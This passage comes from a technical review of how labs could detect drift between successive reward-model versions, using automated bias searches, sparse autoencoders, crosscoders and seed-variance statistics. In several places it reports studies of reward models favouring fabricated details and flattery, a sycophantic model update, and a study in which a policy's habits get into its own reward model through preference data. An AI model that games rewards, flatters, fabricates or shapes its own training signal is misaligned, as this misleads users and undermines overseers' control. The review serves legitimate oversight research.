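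The made-up quotations led Wang and colleagues to write a broader trait by hand, which was giving specific, plausible but false details in answers about events that never happened. The bias strength was +2.52, but Claude preferred the fabricated version only 16% of the time. Read literally, a gap of 2.52 points implies that 93% of labellers would prefer the fabrication.

This bias seems more dangerous than the one for triple spaces, because training can only reinforce what a policy sometimes writes. Language models already invent details, but a policy may never put three spaces between words. The study did not train a policy on the reward model, so it doesn't show which of these biases a policy would learn.

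The search also misses some traits. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted preferences for traits such as section headers and checked whether the first step would propose them. It proposed them most reliably when a fair share of the sampled answers, but not all, had the trait. Variation in later rounds can reach rarer traits, as it did with the spaces. Five rounds of variation also found more than a single large batch did with the same number of candidates, but the researchers ran each set-up only once. They studied only Skywork's V2 series because of the cost, most of which came from calls to Claude.

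### Turning the search on two versions

The same search could look for drift if the old reward model replaced Claude. Wang and colleagues note that their set-up can find traits that one model rates highly and the other rates poorly, whichever two models are used. They did not run it on two releases of a reward model, so what follows is a proposal. They did run a similar test with planted preferences, using two copies of one reward model and raising the score for a trait in one copy while lowering it in the other, but that test covered only the first step of the search.

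A lab would sample answers from its latest policy, score them with both versions of the reward model and put the scores on a common scale. The language model that proposes traits would be shown which answers gained most under the new version, instead of which scored highest. The search would then maximise the drift, B_new(A) − B_old(A), across the candidate traits. A second search that minimised the drift would find traits that had lost reward.

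Replacing Claude with the old version would miss some drift if the search kept its original rule that the second model must be biased against the trait. If the bias strength for praising the user rose from 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations, both versions would be biased towards praise, and the search would reject it. Maximising the difference in bias strength between the two versions avoids this.

The change would also catch habits that look harmless, such as ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" The reward model added about 0.9 points for this phrase with all three rewriters, but Claude showed no preference for or against it. The phrase therefore did not count as a bias and was one of the seven candidates that failed the final test. A search for drift would have found it if an old version of the reward model had not rewarded it.

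Replacing Claude with a reward model would remove most of the cost, because a reward model is much cheaper to run. The lab would still have to pay for the rewrites, and it would lose Claude's opinion on whether a trait is bad. A search through hundreds of candidates will also turn up some changes by chance. The lab could show the few remaining candidates to a judge or a person, and compare them with a list of the changes it meant to make.

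### Scoring every possible word

When answers are very short, a tester can score every possible one. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one. Models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Gemma each scored about 256,000.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. One ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. The two had different base models, which may explain part of the difference.

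Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses of training data meant to make models harmless, and that the reward model therefore learns to penalise the words themselves.

They checked this with a separate set of more than 7,000 named items from EloEverything, a website where users choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. Kendall's tau between two reward models averaged 0.55 on these items, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs. It averaged 0.29 between the reward models and the site's users, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' average rank was 6,591st. The site's users are not a representative sample, but this difference is very large.

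To apply the method to two versions, a lab would subtract each token's old standardised score from its new one and look at the tokens whose scores changed most. If the versions have different vocabularies, it can use the tokens they share. It should ask for the worst thing ever as well as the greatest. If the score for a group's name falls on both questions, the new version probably penalises any mention of the group. If the score falls for "greatest" and rises for "worst", the new version may have learned a more hostile view of the group.

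This search needs no rewrites or judge, so it takes few resources. But one-word answers cannot show flattery, padding or invented facts, and policies rarely produce them. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers with the highest and lowest scores, using the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Many of the results were ungrammatical strings of words, emojis and code. A lab could use such a search to maximise the gap between two versions' scores, but the search might find mainly text that no policy would produce. The lab would also need access to the weights of both versions.

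### Explaining the flips

Another way to find unnamed traits is to look for what the pairs on which the versions disagree have in common. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a method for finding the traits that people's choices favour in a preference dataset. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which here breaks the difference between two responses into a small number of active features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how well the feature predicts which response people chose.

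Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what a model without such explanations could predict. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators for two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals. A lab that adds such votes to its training data might therefore get a reward model that penalises refusals more than the last one. The lab could use this method to spot that risk before training.

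A lab could compare two versions of a reward model by regressing each version's standardised score gaps, instead of human choices, on the features of the same pairs. A feature's drift would be its new coefficient minus its old one. With ordinary linear regression, a single regression on the change in each pair's gap gives the same answer. This method resembles Revel and colleagues' analysis of feature imprints, but the lab would not have to choose the features in advance.

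No source here reports such a comparison between versions, but it should take little effort because it needs no rewrites and can use responses the lab already has. It would miss any trait that those responses lack. Like feature imprints, the coefficients show only associations, which the lab could then check with counterfactual pairs.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to explain why one response to a prompt scored higher than another. The explainer reads both responses and names traits that might account for the difference. The researchers test each explanation by adding the trait to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become examples for further training.

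The training helped, but most explanations still failed at least one test. For a small Skywork V2 model, 41% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% for GPT-4o without special training. The highest pass rate for any of the three reward models in the study was 48%. An untested explanation of a flip is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even if it is plausible.

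A trained explainer can process a new pair without any rewrites. But He and colleagues trained each explainer on one reward model's verdicts, so a lab would probably have to train another for each new version. It may be simpler to keep the two-way test, run it on flips, and score the same rewrites with both versions. If invented quotations explain a flip, adding or removing one should change the new version's score by more than the old version's.

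## Can the inside of a reward model show what changed?

The methods described so far compare only the scores that two versions give. A lab with the weights of both versions can also compare the internal activations behind those scores, which might reveal a change that nobody wrote a probe for. No published study appears to have done this with two successive reward models, so the evidence comes from studies of single reward models and comparisons of ordinary language models.

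### Splitting a score into features

The small layer at the end of a standard reward model is usually linear, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. It takes h, the list of several thousand numbers that makes up the model's internal state at the last token, and turns it into the score:

r = w · h + b.

Here w is a fixed list of numbers, one for each number in h. To compute w · h, we multiply each number in w by the matching number in h and add the results. We can think of w as a direction. The score rises as h moves in that direction and does not change when h moves at right angles to it.

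A sparse autoencoder makes h easier to interpret by rewriting it as a sum of a few active features, chosen from a dictionary of tens of thousands:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + constant,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activation. Because the last layer is linear, the score splits up in the same way:

r ≈ Σ fᵢaᵢ + constant, where aᵢ = w · dᵢ.

The score gains aᵢ points for each unit of the feature's activation. If a flattery feature has an activation of 3 and an aᵢ of 0.1, it adds 0.3 points.

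The split is approximate because a sparse autoencoder never reproduces h perfectly. It can reproduce nearly all of h and still get the score badly wrong if the small part it misses lies along w. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, therefore add a training term that penalises errors along w. To look for flaws, they treat a feature as suspect if its average contribution on known bad responses is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. However, they tested this on a reward function they had inferred from a language model's behaviour before and after training, not on a lab's own reward model.

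Some reward models combine several outputs instead of ending in a single direction. ArmoRM, an open reward model, has 19 outputs and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The same feature can therefore add more to the reward on one prompt than on another.

### Features in single reward models

An early blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describes searching for features in a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features penalised web addresses or rewarded phrases such as "You're right". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score.

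A reader of the post then counted web addresses in the training data. In 940 pairs only the rejected response contained "https://", and in 199 only the preferred one did, so the penalty probably came from the data. A lab could trace an unexpected feature in a new version back to its training data the same way.

The features explained only part of the score differences. Even removing several related features together often failed to close the gap between two responses' scores. The autoencoders also worked worse on later layers, which is a problem because the formula for aᵢ is exact only at the end of the model. Features from a middle layer pass through many more steps before they affect the score.

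In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by making the score exactly a weighted sum of feature activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3 models, discarded all the later layers, and attached the scoring layer directly to the autoencoder's features. One feature with a positive weight was active on calculations and programming, and another on ethical considerations. Changing the weights on a few safety features shifted the scores of the targeted responses and barely affected others. Zhang and colleagues report that the design also outperformed conventional reward models.

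A lab that built every version this way, with the same frozen autoencoder, could compare the weights one by one, but it would first need to check which texts activate each feature in both versions. Zhang and colleagues kept training the layers that feed into the autoencoder, so a feature that was active on polite thanks in one version might be active on flattery in the next, and its weight would then mean something different.

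*SAFER* (2025) looks for safety features in a finished reward model and tests them by using them to choose which training data to corrupt or clean. Comparing reward models could therefore also help find the training pairs most closely linked to a feature whose value has changed.

### Does a contribution show a cause?

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying the insides of reward models and tests it on ArmoRM and the second Skywork release, v0.2. The library can split a score into sparse features, but Nadaf had not yet run that analysis. The published tests instead split the score among 64 larger components, two for each of the model's 32 layers.

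Nadaf compared two measures of each component's importance. The first was its direct contribution to the score, calculated with w. The second came from activation patching. Nadaf replaced the component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reran the rest of the model, and measured how much the score changed.

The two measures, direct contribution and patching effect, disagreed, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the largest direct contribution was 5.60 points, from a component in the last layer, but patching components like this had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the model can compensate for a late component, whereas everything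 downstream depends on the early ones.

This test used only one preference pair for each of three qualities, so the averages are rough. Its results also apply less to sparse features at the end of the model than to components in the middle. If h is the state that the linear layer reads, nothing after it can compensate for a removed feature, so removing one changes the score by exactly its contribution. But that change does not show which trait in the text activated the feature, or whether the feature's label is right.

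Another of Nadaf's results shows how labels can mislead. Nadaf calculated directions for six concepts in the Skywork model from contrasting pairs of texts. Moving the internal state along the "agreement" direction raised the score the most. Yet in a behavioural test of two pairs, the same model gave sycophantic responses lower scores. The directions for confidence and for hedging, which are nearly opposites, both raised the score. All six directions may have picked up something else that the texts had in common.

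A feature's label can be wrong even when intervening on the feature changes the score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates this with a small invented network. In a reward model, one part of the state might track flattery but have no effect on the score, while another part affects the score but is normally inactive. A direction that mixes the two will seem to detect flattery, and pushing the state along it will change the score, even though the model never uses flattery to compute it. The safest check is therefore to change the text, using counterfactual pairs like those used in behavioural probes, and see whether both the feature and the score respond.

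### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version would produce two dictionaries of features, and feature 500 in one might not match anything in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the crosscoder to address this problem. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and produces one shared set of feature activations. It reconstructs each model's activations from that set with a separate decoder, so every feature has one activation but two directions, dᵢ,old and dᵢ,new.

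The lengths of these directions show how much each model uses the feature. The relative decoder norm is

‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖).

In a crosscoder trained on both models, the new model's share of a feature's decoder norm is about 0.5 if the models share the feature, close to 1 if only the new model has it, and close to 0 if only the old model does. Lindsey and colleagues used a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They found four to five thousand features exclusive to each model, though most of these were hard to interpret.

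For reward models, the useful quantity is aᵢ. We first put both versions' scores on one scale, by dividing each version's w and b by the standard deviation of its centred scores. The score of a response under each version is then

r_old ≈ Σ fᵢaᵢ,old + constant and r_new ≈ Σ fᵢaᵢ,new + constant,

where each aᵢ uses that version's own w and dᵢ. Subtracting the first from the second gives

r_new − r_old ≈ Σ fᵢ(aᵢ,new − aᵢ,old) + constant.

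In this invented example, one response to a prompt is flattering and the other is frank. If a flattery feature has an activation of 3 on the flattering response and its value rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the change raises that response's score by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The constant cancels when we compare the two responses.

| Feature | Activation: flattering | Activation: frank | aᵢ, old → new | Effect on the flattering response's lead, old → new |
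|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 3 | 0 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 1.2 |
| Specific advice | 1 | 2 | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.6 → −0.6 |
| Vagueness | 2 | 1 | −0.2 → −0.3 | −0.2 → −0.3 |
| Total | | | | −0.5 → 0.3 |

The old version preferred the frank response by 0.5, and the new one prefers the flattering response by 0.3. The flattery feature accounts for the flip. The greater penalty for vagueness made the shift toward the flattering response slightly smaller.

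The relative decoder norm could miss this change. Suppose the flattery feature has the same direction in both versions and only w has changed. The norm is then exactly 0.5, so the feature looks shared even though its value has quadrupled. Conversely, a feature exclusive to the new version has no effect on the score if its direction is at right angles to w. To look for reward drift, a lab should rank features by the change in aᵢ multiplied by how much the feature's activation varies between responses, rather than by how exclusive they are.

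Two studies have done something close to this with language models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features across checkpoints from a model's initial training, and combines the relative decoder norm with an estimate of each feature's effect on the model's answers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sorts shared features by whether training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected them. Neither studies reward models, where aᵢ would give each feature's effect on the score directly.

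### When the versions use a feature differently

The derivation assumes that a feature is equally active in both versions, because a crosscoder gives it a single activation for both. But the new version might detect flattery in responses where the old one did not.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, which studied small language models before and after training on a stronger model's feedback. The feature directions were almost identical before and after training. To see whether the model used the features differently, they put one checkpoint's activations into both of the small model's inputs to the crosscoder, then did the same with the other checkpoint's activations. They call this the swap readout.

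It showed that training created no new features. More than 98% of the frequently used features changed how often they were active by less than 20%. But about one in ten of the features active on any given token had changed. In one setting, a feature for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, a change that comparing directions alone would have missed.

With separate activations for the two versions, the change in a feature's contribution is

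f_new a_new − f_old a_old.

Suppose the flattery feature's activation rises from 2 to 3 and its value rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Its contribution, activation times value, then rises by 1.0, from 0.2 to 1.2. The higher value accounts for 0.75 of that rise (the average activation, 2.5, times the 0.3 increase in value), and the higher activation accounts for the other 0.25 (the average value, 0.25, times the increase of 1 in activation). Using a single activation of 2.5 for both models would show only the 0.75.

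The swap readout relies on the two checkpoints being similar. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the checkpoints' activations differed by only 7–12% in size. Two reward models trained from the same base might be that close, but two with different bases would not be.

### Features that only look new

Crosscoders can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens, both caused by the original training method's penalty on the length of each direction.

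In complete shrinkage, one model uses a concept more weakly than the other, and the penalty reduces the weaker model's direction for that concept to zero. If this happened to the flattery feature, its old value would appear to be 0 instead of 0.1. The lab would conclude that the new version had started to reward flattery, and would estimate the change as 1.2 points instead of 0.9.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two features, one for each model. The old flattery feature would seem to lose 0.3 points and a new one to gain 1.2. The total change would still be 0.9, but it would look as though one trait had replaced another.

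Minder and colleagues devised a test for both problems. For a feature that looks exclusive to one model, the test measures how well the feature explains the other model's activations, including the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original method found 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most failed the test. They also tried BatchTopK, a method that keeps a fixed number of the most active features and has no penalty on length. Most of the features that looked exclusive under this method passed.

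Features that really are exclusive to one model can still be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated concepts. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so when the dictionary is too small, training favours shared features, and the remaining exclusive features tend to cover several concepts each. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for frequent shared patterns made the exclusive ones much clearer.

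### Tests with known differences

New reward models often start from the same base as their predecessors and differ only in some of the training data, so the internal changes may be small. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a crosscoder designed for small changes. Most of its features are reserved for differences between the two models and are trained to predict how the activations differ.

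They tested it on ten language models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking cakes. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version, added or subtracted them, and checked whether the quirk grew stronger or weaker. Their method found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for the method with reserved shared features and at most five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders.

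The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative decoder norms for the reserved features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. A lab could run the same check on its reward models. A harder check would use two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, because their internals would differ even though the lab had not changed what it rewards.

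Comparing reward models is a different problem when the base model changes too. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, by giving each model a set of features that the other could not use. They found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Adding or subtracting the Qwen feature changed how Qwen answered questions about China but had almost no effect on Llama. In another pair, they found a feature they had not known to look for, which made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

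Most of the exclusive features, however, did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, the method found more of the true differences than earlier crosscoders but usually raised more false alarms. The results also depended on chance. In three training runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. A lab that trained one crosscoder and found no differences therefore could not rule out a change.

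Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing the finished language models in this way could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. But if OpenAI is right that the primary reward signal lost influence within the mixture of rewards, that signal's features might have looked the same before and after the update.

### What remains untested for reward models

Three questions need testing before a lab could rely on this method. The first is whether a crosscoder can reproduce two reward models' scores accurately enough, probably with the extra penalty along w that Beigi and colleagues used. The second is whether a few dozen features account for most of the score, since nobody could read through a list of thousands of small contributions. The third is whether a change in aᵢ predicts the drift that counterfactual pairs would show.

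Getting enough training data could be a practical problem, because the linear layer reads only the last token and each response therefore supplies only one useful state. A crosscoder for language models can learn from every token. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. Zhang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the last tokens of 50 million sequences, so collecting data on this scale is feasible.

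A good first experiment would use a known change, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' fine-tuning of reward models against vague answers. A crosscoder trained on the models from before and after the fine-tuning should show features for vagueness losing value. If it also showed large changes in many unrelated features, researchers could use counterfactual pairs to test whether those changes were real side effects or errors.

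*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, notes that it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a feature. The same would be true of reward models, where a feature could gain value because of new labels, a different base model or chance.

The method also needs to outperform simpler ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using a language model that reads their responses and a sparse autoencoder. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. The language model described the change as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder's description referred to pipe and hyphen characters. The two methods were about equally accurate. For reward models, the simple alternative is to have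 a language model read the flips, which costs far less than training a crosscoder. A crosscoder would be most useful where it found something that reading the flips had missed.

### Graders that reason in text

This approach does not directly apply to graders that reason before giving a verdict. *RightDiff* explains that a generative reward model writes out a judgement and then states a preference. It has no final layer that turns one internal state into a score, so it has no w.

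If the verdict is the letter A or B, the difference between the output directions for the two letters could stand in for w, because the model's preference for A over B at that point depends on this difference. But by then the written reasoning has usually determined the verdict, so the most important feature might just be "the text above favours A", which would not explain why.

A crosscoder also needs both models' activations on the same text, and two graders will write different reasoning about the same pair of responses. The lab could give both graders identical reasoning and compare their verdicts, but this would test only how they get from reasoning to verdict. It could also have each grader give a verdict based on the other's reasoning. If the verdict depends on the reasoning and not on which grader completes it, the change lies in what the new grader writes, which the lab can examine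 by comparing the two graders' written judgements. These may leave out some of what influenced the verdict, so the lab would have to edit the responses to test any explanation it found there.

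## How much change is normal, and how much is acceptable?

Some drift comes only from the random seed, which sets the starting values of newly added parameters and the order of the preference pairs in training. A lab has to know how much models trained with different seeds usually differ before it can tell whether a new version's drift is unusual.

### Variation between identical training runs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) directly measures how much reward models vary between training runs. The researchers trained five reward models that differed only in their seeds and tested them on RewardBench 2. They then trained five more with a single seed, so that only small rounding differences in the hardware could make the models differ.

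| Domain | Standard deviation across five seeds (points) | Standard deviation with one seed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Maths | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all six | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Averaging across domains hides most of the variation between seeds, because a seed that lowers the score in one domain often raises it in another. Scores varied most in the Ties domain, where several answers are equally good. This makes sense because preference data does little to separate answers such as "green" and "red", so the seed can determine which one scores higher.

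The single seed used for the reruns happened to score 9 points higher on safety than the average of the five seeds. A lab that trained one version with a typical seed and the next with this one would see a large increase in its safety score, even if it changed nothing but the seed.

These figures also help interpret the changes between the first two Skywork releases, where the Gemma model's scores in four RewardBench 2 domains moved by 2.7 to 3.3 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or 2.7 to 5.1 points in these domains. All four changes could therefore be due to chance, although the comparison is rough because Skywork's models and training differ from those used to produce these figures.

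The amount of variation depends on the test, so a lab has to measure it separately for each of its own tests. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) compares two training methods on the original RewardBench, with five seeds each. The difference between the methods had a margin of error of 2.1 points for reasoning but only 0.5 for safety, which was one of the noisier domains in the other study.

The error bars on most benchmark scores show only how much a score depends on which questions the test includes, so they leave out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the variation from the choice of questions.

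Reward models with similar accuracy can also disagree often. In *Helping or Herding?*, an early Google study, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five copies of a small language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. Accuracy on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Some of those choices were probably between nearly equal responses. The disagreement grew as a policy trained on one of the reward models, because the policy's responses moved away from the preference data.

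This variation can affect the finished policy. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), 29% of small policies trained on a noisy reward ended up worse than their starting model, as scored by a larger reward model. Only 5% did when training was more cautious about responses with uncertain scores.

Graders may be steadier. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) built a set of rubrics five times from different samples of preference data, and the standard deviation of accuracy stayed below 0.45 points on all four benchmarks. But each run produced different rubrics, so similar accuracy could again hide different preferences.

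### What a new base model brings

Eisenstein et al. found that reward models agreed more when they shared a pretrained model. Retraining an old version several times from the same pretrained model will therefore understate how much can change when a lab switches to a new pretrained model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten open reward models rank two groups of words from psychology: agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words, such as "love" and "friendship". Some of the same researchers had earlier tested these models with a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The 2026 study used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

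On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, so the models were not simply scoring certain words higher on every prompt. The average rankings differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.40–0.43). If the rankings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Llama-based ranking of agency words would be higher than a Gemma-based one about 61% of the time.

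The ten models came from several developers, so differences in training could have contributed. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

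Increasing the training data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. But when reward models built on Qwen were tested, their gap with both Llama and Gemma remained after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also large in two models that another developer had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may help preserve its values too.

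Before any reward training, the preferences were already present in the probabilities the base models gave to the same words. A lab can therefore change which values it rewards by moving to a new base model, even if it keeps every label. To measure this, it can train an extra reward model from the new base on the old data. Comparing that model with the old version shows the effect of changing the base, and comparing it with the new version shows the effect of changing the data.

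The controlled runs used small models, and one-word answers are a narrow test. But a related comparison of the language models themselves found the same split between "freedom" and "love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

### How a policy's writing can change the reward

Preference data can change even when a lab keeps the same labellers and instructions, because labs often collect pairs of responses from the current policy. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how a policy's tendencies can get into the reward model this way.

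Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half were good answers that mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor answers that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1, standing in for human labellers, ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

When GPT-4.1, the labeller, compared two answers with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the better answers usually contained the word, so it appeared only in the preferred answer in 41% of the preference pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.1%. A reward model trained on these pairs learned the opposite preference. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer containing "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning on that reward then raised the share of the policy's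 answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

People labelled the original answers much as GPT-4.1 did, so the effect does not depend on the labeller being a language model. In a best-of-n test, mixing just 5% of the affected pairs into an ordinary preference dataset was enough to spread the habit.

A policy can do this "tampering" without a goal or any awareness of its training, as long as it has a habit that tends to accompany its better answers. Hahm and colleagues created this correlation deliberately and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The habit spread less when they weakened the correlation and did not spread when they removed it. Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models also spread partly through text that earlier models had written, although that text was used as fine-tuning data.

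Collecting new pairs from the latest policy helped only slowly. Once almost every answer mentioned "AI", both answers in most new pairs did, so the word was no longer more common in the preferred answers. By the fifth round the habit grew much less, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

### Is a six-point rise in flattery unusual?

Suppose a lab retrains its old reward model five times with different seeds and tests the copies on pairs of responses, one flattering and one frank. On average, the copies score the flattering response higher in 50% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between copies. The new version scores it higher in 56% of pairs.

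The rise is four standard deviations. If the lab knew the true average and standard deviation, and the variation followed a bell curve, chance would produce a gap this large only about 6 times in 100,000. But five copies give only a rough estimate of either figure. Student's t-test allows for this:

t = (56 − 50) / (1.5 × √(1 + 1/5)) = 3.65.

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new version's own random variation, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty in the average of the five copies. With so few copies, p is about 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if only the seed had changed.

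That would be fairly strong evidence if flattery were the only trait the lab tested. If it tested 200 traits, about four would look this unusual by chance. The Bonferroni correction keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00025. With five copies, the new version would have to prefer flattery about 70% of the time to meet that threshold. With twenty copies and the same standard deviation, 57% would be enough.

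If twenty retrainings cost too much, a lab can instead combine the estimates of variation from many traits. If these show that the true standard deviation is close to 1.5 points, p falls to about 0.0003, and chance alone would make an average of only 0.05 traits out of 200 look this unusual. This works only for traits that vary by similar amounts, and the RewardBench 2 results show that some vary nearly four times as much as others.

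To find out whether the rise came from the seed, the lab would have to retrain the new version as well. Testing the current copy on more pairs could only confirm that this copy prefers flattery, and another copy trained on the same data might not. If five copies of the new version also averaged 56%, with the same spread, p would be about 0.0002.

### How small differences grow

A small preference in the reward model can lead to a large change in the policy's behaviour. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses and selection keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose half of the policy's responses are flattering, and the reward model scores a random flattering response above a random frank one 56% of the time. The share of selected responses that are flattering then depends on how the scores are distributed.

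| Responses to choose from | Flattering winners, if scores are spread evenly | Flattering winners, if scores follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 56% | 55% |
| 16 | 69% | 59% |
| 64 | 93% | 62% |

When scores are spread evenly, frank responses score between 0 and 1, and flattery adds 0.06. Only a flattering response can score above 1, and the chance that at least one does rises with the number of responses, n. When n is four or more, the chance that a frank response scores highest is close to ½ × 0.97ⁿ. When scores follow a bell curve, a frank response can also get an exceptional score, so the bias grows more slowly with n.

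The share of flattering responses can keep growing if a lab trains the policy on the winning responses and repeats this. In the bell-curve case, each round of best-of-16 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.46. If the spread of scores stays the same, about 87% of responses will be flattering after five rounds.

Experiments have produced even faster growth. In a version of their study with no trigger phrase, Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-16 selection raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 45% to 97%. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar change in reinforcement learning. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in their data, but about half of the policy's responses after training on three of five reward models. Averaging all five reward models did not prevent this. Copies of a reward model can share an error, so agreement between them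 does not show that a preference is harmless.

The training method also affects how much a model amplifies an imbalance in its training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on survey answers in different mixtures, for example 70% from Democrats' majority views and 30% from Republicans'. The trained models usually leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. This effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and asking models to reason before answering also reduced it.

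### Why some changes never reach the policy

Other changes in the reward have almost no effect on behaviour. A preference for triple spaces, for example, may never matter, because a policy is unlikely to write them.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model can also block a change. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, generated a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts on political and social topics. In one experiment they labelled every supporting response as better, and in another every opposing one. They trained a small Llama model on these labels with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. The model's average support for immigration did not change in the first experiment and fell by 2 percentage points in the second, even though the labels were opposite. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, as did DPO,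 which trains the model directly on the pairs.

In the two popular preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in style, such as length and tone, and little in the values they expressed. Retraining a reward model on such data may therefore change how it scores style more than how it scores political views.

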